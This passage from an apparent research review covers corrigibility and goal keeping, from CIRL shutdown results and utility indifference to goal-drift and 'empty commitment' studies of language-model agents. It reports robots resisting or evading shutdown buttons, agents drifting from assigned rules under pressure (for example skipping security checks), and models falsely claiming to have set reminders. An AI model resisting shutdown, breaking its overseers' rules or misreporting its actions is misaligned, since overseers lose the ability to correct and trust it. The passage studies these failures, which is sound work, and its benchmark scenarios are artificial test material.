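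In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the person cared about ten features and chose among ten actions. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err toward including too many features rather than too few.

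They also tested robots that misjudge how often the person makes mistakes. A robot that uses maximum likelihood, choosing the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, takes the same actions as it would with the correct error rate. If it overestimates the error rate, it scales up all its estimated preferences by the same factor, so their relative importance does not change. The actions of the robot that is optimal when its model is correct can change, because it also relies on a prior. The result for the maximum likelihood robot assumes that the person's mistakes follow the pattern in the robot's model, in which the person is always more likely to choose a better action than a worse one.

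The maximum-likelihood robot can also check for missing features. If it had received only one order, it would nearly always obey, unless no preferences in its model could explain that order. Milli and colleagues therefore have it obey the first ten orders and test whether it would have followed each one based on that order alone. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks a feature, so it continues to obey. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

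*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the robot's model of its own actions can defeat this check. Suppose the robot treats two different actions as the same, and whenever it tries to perform either, it performs the worse one. It predicts every order correctly during the trial period but always does the wrong thing afterwards. If the better action is to shut down, the robot ignores orders to shut down even though its test shows perfect accuracy.

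Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it takes it whatever the human orders. In 5 per cent of all cases the robot is faulty and the risky action is bad, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human expects a loss overall.

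Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help. The robot is uncertain about the outcome, but both possible outcomes look better to it than shutting down, which is worth 0. The earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the robot has correct beliefs about what the human wants. Carey notes that an incorrect prior could cause the same failure.

If the programmers instead force the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But this works only if the robot must pass through a state where the human can shut it down. If another route to the risky outcome avoids that state, the faulty robot takes it.

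### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already raised this difficulty in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and preserves their ability to shut it down, including in any new agents it builds. They warned that uncertainty about the goal might not be enough. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. Because the system is uncertain only about what satisfies people, and not about whether satisfaction is the right goal, it might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

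Soares and colleagues studied a simpler version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button and otherwise pursue its normal goal, which may be flawed. It should not try to cause or prevent a press, and any agents it builds should also obey the button. If the agent values shutting down too little, it will try to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If it values shutting down too much, it will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by alarming them.

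To balance the two, Soares and colleagues examined a variation on Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference. It adjusts the value of shutdown to match the value of normal work. If U_N is the utility function for normal work and U_S the one for shutting down, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if someone does. For each action a, the adjustment is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

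Suppose the robot expects normal work to be worth 10 and shutdown to be worth 1. The adjustment is then 9, so the robot expects 10 in either case and has no reason to use any resources to change the probability of a press.

But the adjustment also removes the robot's reason to preserve the button. Suppose the robot is writing software for a second cart, and making that cart obey the button would reduce the value of normal work from 10 to 9.99. Leaving the feature out would be disastrous if someone pressed the button, but f would compensate the robot for that loss, so the robot leaves it out to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still leads agents to act as if they had incorrect beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

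A coin toss illustrates another failure of their variation. Heads is worth 10 to the agent's normal goal and tails is worth 0, so the agent expects 5 if it just watches. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Nobody else presses the button, so if there is no press, the coin must have landed heads. The expected value of normal work given no press is therefore 10, and f makes a press worth 10 too. The agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

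This happens because the agent chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes indifference approaches from ignorance approaches, in which an agent acts as if shutdown will never happen, but reports that the two are equivalent in a certain sense. Soares and colleagues suggest a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They consider the cart problem harder because the compensation that causes it seems fairly central to the technique.

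Carey tested a simple form of indifference in which the robot receives as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing once it reached the button. The robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it even slightly worse off, but it avoids the button if it can gain a little by doing so, for instance by reusing its parts. Carey recommends a small module that programmers can verify separately and that can override the rest of the system. The robot would still need a reason not to remove the module, even if its goals were badly wrong.

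### Recent results and what they assume

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model humans who reason imperfectly and communicate their preferences through messages that may carry a penalty for sending. They assume that the AI is trying to maximise the human's utility, and find that it will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about that utility. This uncertainty may not be sufficient. Carey's faulty robot is uncertain about the outcome, but carrying on is the better choice under both of the values it considers possible.

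In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight, possibly many times. The original game is the special case in which the human either lets a single action go ahead or switches the AI off. The analysis assumes a structure that arises, for example, when the AI and the human share a reward. The AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from built-in uncertainty about what the human wants, so the risk moves from the prior to the rewards. If the robot learned in training that interrupting nurses lowers its reward, and nobody penalised it for handing over the wrong medicine, it could learn not to ask.

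Other work shows that an agent may not identify the right goal even if its model includes that goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a robot that has two candidate goals and watches what a person does. Suppose a nurse sends the robot to the lift, and the medicine could be for ward 3 or ward 5, both upstairs. Sending it to the lift is the best action for either goal, so if no other action is equally good, the robot learns nothing about which ward she means.

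Now suppose the lift is the only good way to ward 3, the true destination, but the lift and the ramp are equally good ways to ward 5. A nurse who always chooses one of the best routes, at random if there is a tie, would send the robot to the lift with probability 1 if she meant ward 3 and one half if she meant ward 5. If the robot started with equal confidence in both wards and she sends it to the lift, it should now give ward 3 a probability of two thirds. It is still uncertain even though the nurse made no mistake. She could remove the doubt by naming the ward, provided the robot understands the name and its model includes that ward.

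Finally, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that can change the concepts in their own models. An agent that simplifies its model to perform better on a narrow measure might discard a concept that people need to correct it, such as consent or harm. It would then treat their corrections as random errors or isolated exceptions. The paper derives this risk from a theoretical framework and illustrates it with experiments, but does not claim to have shown it in deployed systems. If a robot deleted noise from its model because noise had never affected its delivery times, it would lack the same feature as the other robot, which ignored the nurse's choice of route because of that gap. Milli and colleagues' simulations suggest that keeping the feature would have done little harm.

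## Goals and promises in language-model agents

The agents described so far keep their goals in a dedicated component, such as a list of intentions or a utility function. Many newer agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text and can call software tools. Their goals usually exist only as text, which the model interprets anew each time it responds.

### Goals held as text

Suppose a language model controls the hospital robot. Before each response, the model reads its context, which begins with a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions. The context also contains the order to take the medicine to ward 3 by noon, use the lift, and stay out of ward 5, where patients are asleep. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent reasons over the text so far, calls a tool, observes the result and adds each step to the context. The agent's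 plans and notes go into the context too. Training also shapes what the model does, for instance by inclining it to protect privacy, and this may conflict with its instructions.

A BDI interpreter keeps a list of intentions, and a programmer can attach success and failure conditions to each goal. A language-model agent often has no such conditions. The operator can write "stop if the doctor cancels the order" in the prompt, but usually no separate program checks for a cancellation, so the model has to apply the instruction at the right moment. If the prompt doesn't mention cancellations, the agent's response to one depends on its training and the rest of the context.

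An explicit record would make the dependence easier to check. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* lists questions that should be answerable from its records, including which goal an intention serves, what plan it specifies, what justifies it, and when it starts and ends. If the robot recorded the doctor's order as the justification for the delivery, a program could find every intention that the cancellation affects.

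A model can also lose text from its context, because it can read only a limited amount at once. When the context grows too long, the surrounding software typically asks the model for a summary and continues from that, a process called compaction. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that compaction at fixed intervals often interrupts an active subgoal and erases information the model still needs.

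Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what the summaries leave out. In one of their benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The prompt sets three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and about two were missing by the tenth. The goal survived because the agent could reread its files, but the rules existed only in the context. This part of the study used two programming tasks, and another language model judged which rules were missing.

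Compaction had much less effect on the finished work. When the researchers made it happen earlier and more often, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same, so a benchmark that scores only the result could miss the lost rules. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about six times as often when they covered how to work and what to leave alone as when they described what to build.

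The hospital robot could likewise be left with a summary that mentions ward 3 and noon but not ward 5. It might then take a shortcut past the sleeping patients without having decided to ignore the rule. In BDI terms, it would have lost an intention even though none of the conditions for dropping it were met.

### What would show that a model intends something

Researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions. BDI logics do not settle this, because they start from beliefs, desires and intentions, which nobody can directly observe in a trained model. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instead define intention by the agent's reasons for acting. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, supposing that other action were certain to cause the same outcome.

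In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 10 and the garage is worth 6 to Bob, so the fire is worth 4 and doing nothing is worth 0. If he were certain to get the payment anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he would not set the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still set the fire. He therefore does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will do so.

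More formally, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and U its utility. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if, for some π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set would do. The second condition excludes irrelevant side effects. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would not donate for any one of these alone. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that the charity also sends her. The full definition applies the test only in circumstances where the agent's choice makes a difference.

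An agent can therefore intend an outcome only if its decision can influence the outcome and the outcome can influence the agent's utility. Alice's car fails the second condition. The definition also gives the right answer for the dentist's patient from the logics of intention. If the pain were guaranteed whatever she chose, skipping the filling would be no more attractive to her, so she does not intend the pain, even if she is certain it will come. Means do count as intended. The hospital robot intends to get upstairs, because it would have no reason to take the lift if it were certain to get there anyway.

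These are the influences in the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. Because that model is hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent finds the best policy after any change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

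They applied the test to earlier results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right, so it was not running there just to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

The researchers also tried the test on GPT-4. A user asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention. In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

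One demonstration gave a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a simple reading of the test, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the extra sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The sentence was meant only to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it could also have changed the model's beliefs or goals. The exchanges were illustrative, so they do not show how often the test gives the right answer.

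A designer could test the hospital robot by telling it that the medicine is already in ward 3. If it turned back, that would be evidence that it had intended the delivery. If it carried on, it might have some other goal or might not have believed the message.

### Whether agents keep an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. Their agent manages investments for a fictional firm. The system prompt gives it one goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invests in. Some stocks suit this goal and others suit the competing goal of profit, so its trades show which goal it is pursuing. The agent receives emails and news articles that favour the competing goal but contain no instruction to switch.

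The main score measures how much less of its budget the agent invests in line with its goal under pressure than in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2, and the maximum is 1. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each test.

When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue only its own goal and completely ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

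That instruction helped less when the agent had to switch goals. In a second test, it had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then reduce emissions instead. Agents drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made the wrong investments in 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they had bought in the first phase than at buying the right new ones.

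To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long, meaningless message. Drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead filled the agent's earlier replies with noise, drift rose with the number of noisy replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

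*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with its full history in their context. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

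When the inherited history included a 32-step first phase and a failed switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models identified the right goal and bought suitable stocks with new money, but kept the unsuitable stocks they already had. Newer models therefore keep to a goal better, but many can still drift when they inherit a bad history. A similar test in a simulated emergency room produced less inherited drift, so the result also depends on the task.

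Drift can also depend on the content of the goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule to follow throughout, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. Under one rule, the agent had to skip a repeated security check to save time. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth task was breaking it in every run. It drifted far less when the rule required the check and the comments favored speed. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted most clearly in the opposite direction, away from a rule protecting privacy.

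### Drift and justified revision

An agent that departs from its instructions may have a good reason. The earlier test for a changed plan also works here when applied to the person who set the goal. If that person would have set a different goal knowing what the agent now knows, the agent has reason to revise the goal, or at least to ask. An agent has drifted if it changes course only because of repeated pressure or the pattern of its past actions.

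The comments in Saebo and colleagues' experiments show why the two are hard to separate. In one case, a rule requires the agent to pass on user records without anonymising them, under an authorised data agreement. The most forceful comment says that external auditors have found a critical privacy problem and that the practice must stop immediately. The operator would probably want the agent to stop if the comment is genuine, but if an attacker planted it, obeying it would let a stranger overrule the operator. An agent could decline the task and ask, but the main score leaves out refusals and counts only whether the agent follows or breaks the rule.

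In the emergency-room test, the assigned goal is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, although critically ill patients have a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. The score measures only departure from the assigned goal, so an agent that puts the sickest patients first counts as drifting, even if many people would think it was right to do so.

An agent can also fail by not changing its goal when it should. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to make the goal low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although a version of Sonnet that reasons at length before answering usually switched. An agent that just repeats its earlier actions would fail this test, even though it would score perfectly on a test where the goal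 stays the same.

When a user message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Following the user is drift only if the user had no authority to change the goal. In the hospital, a doctor might be allowed to cancel a delivery while a visitor is not, and a robot can apply that distinction only if its instructions or training include it.

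### Promises an agent cannot keep

A goal concerns what an agent is trying to do, while a promise creates an obligation to someone else. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, follow earlier work by Munindar Singh and others in defining such a commitment by six elements:

⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time δ, unless the release ρ applies. For example, the robot (x) may promise a nurse (y) to bring the medicine to ward 3 (α) by noon (δ) once the pharmacy has filled the order (φ), unless she says she no longer needs it (ρ). If the lift breaks, the robot can drop its intention to take the lift, but it still owes the nurse the medicine. With a joint persistent goal, by contrast, an agent that finds the goal impossible only has to tell its partner so.

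Tang and colleagues studied promises that the agent could never have kept, which they call empty commitments. For example, a chatbot may reply "I'll remind you tomorrow" when it runs only in response to messages and cannot schedule anything. The error concerns the agent's own abilities and is present as soon as it makes the promise. An agent can also make an empty commitment because it lacks the necessary tool, such as email, or because it promises that a colleague will call when it has no way to ask one.

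One study tested four open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters each, on 293 requests to do something later. Without any tools or information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses: 37.2 per cent contained an empty promise, and 8.7 per cent falsely reported that the model had already done something, such as setting a reminder. With a scheduling tool, the failure rate fell to 14.8 per cent. In some of the remaining failures, the model made a promise it could have kept but never called the scheduler.

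The exact rates depend on the requests and on the automated checker that labelled the responses. Researchers wrote about half of the requests from templates. Models failed less often, 26.2 per cent of the time, on requests adapted from real voice commands. The checker's labels matched human labels in 77 per cent of cases, and it tended to label too many responses as failures. After allowing for these false alarms, Tang and colleagues estimated that the main rate was at least 31.5 per cent.

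A larger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses under the same conditions. Its failure rate was low mostly because it told users what it couldn't do. However, it also judged the responses, including its own.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the smaller models: adding plain facts about when the agent runs and what it remembers, adding instructions to use the right tool or decline, and having the checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite. The table gives the changes in percentage points. A wrong refusal means declining a request the agent could have carried out.

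| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrong refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

If an agent knows that it will not run tomorrow, that can stop it from promising a reminder, but it does not make the agent use a scheduler to send one. Rewriting the promise as an honest reply does not make the agent use a scheduler either, so the user still has no reminder.

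### Putting BDI structures around a model

Several designers propose letting a language model suggest plans while other software manages the agent's commitments. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes three controls for managing them. An adoption filter determines whether a proposed goal becomes an intention, for example by checking that it is feasible. An execution monitor checks whether conditions still support the intention. A reconsideration policy specifies which signals make the agent plan again, and how often.

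If the model controlling the hospital robot proposed taking the lift, the filter could check that the lift was in service before the robot set off. If the doors then stayed shut, the monitor could detect this, and the policy could require a new plan after three failed calls. The rule against entering ward 5 could be a condition in the filter, so that compacting the model's context would not affect it.

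Nowaczyk offers these controls as design guidance and illustrates them with an imagined agent that diagnoses vehicle faults. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes an "activation gate" for assistants that run continuously. The gate determines whether the agent should act, ask, wait or do nothing, given the situation and the agent's commitments, authority and uncertainty. The assistant works under a standing mandate that the person it serves can revoke. Ferreira states that the paper reports no empirical results.

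*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology* goes beyond proposing a design by combining it with language models and with a working reasoning platform. Its tests with language models examine whether the design helps a model detect inconsistencies and describe mental states coherently. Good results on these tests would not show that an agent keeps its goals or drops them at the right time.

Of the methods researchers have measured, Tang and colleagues' checker is the closest to an adoption filter. It tests whether a promise is feasible before the user sees it. Researchers have also measured simpler changes to prompts. In Arike and colleagues' first test, a stronger prompt greatly reduced drift. Menon and colleagues tried a more explicit prompt on models with a bad history, and it clearly helped GPT-5-mini but made little difference to most of the others.

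Keeping a fuller record does not necessarily help either. Salle and colleagues saved the agent's whole history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers, this barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores do not measure whether agents used the file to recover forgotten rules.

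A filter also depends on accurate information. Tang and colleagues' checker can use a list of the agent's tools, which the operator knows exactly. The hospital robot's filter would have to rely on the building's status feed, and if that were wrong, the robot might promise the nurse a delivery by noon and be unable to make it.
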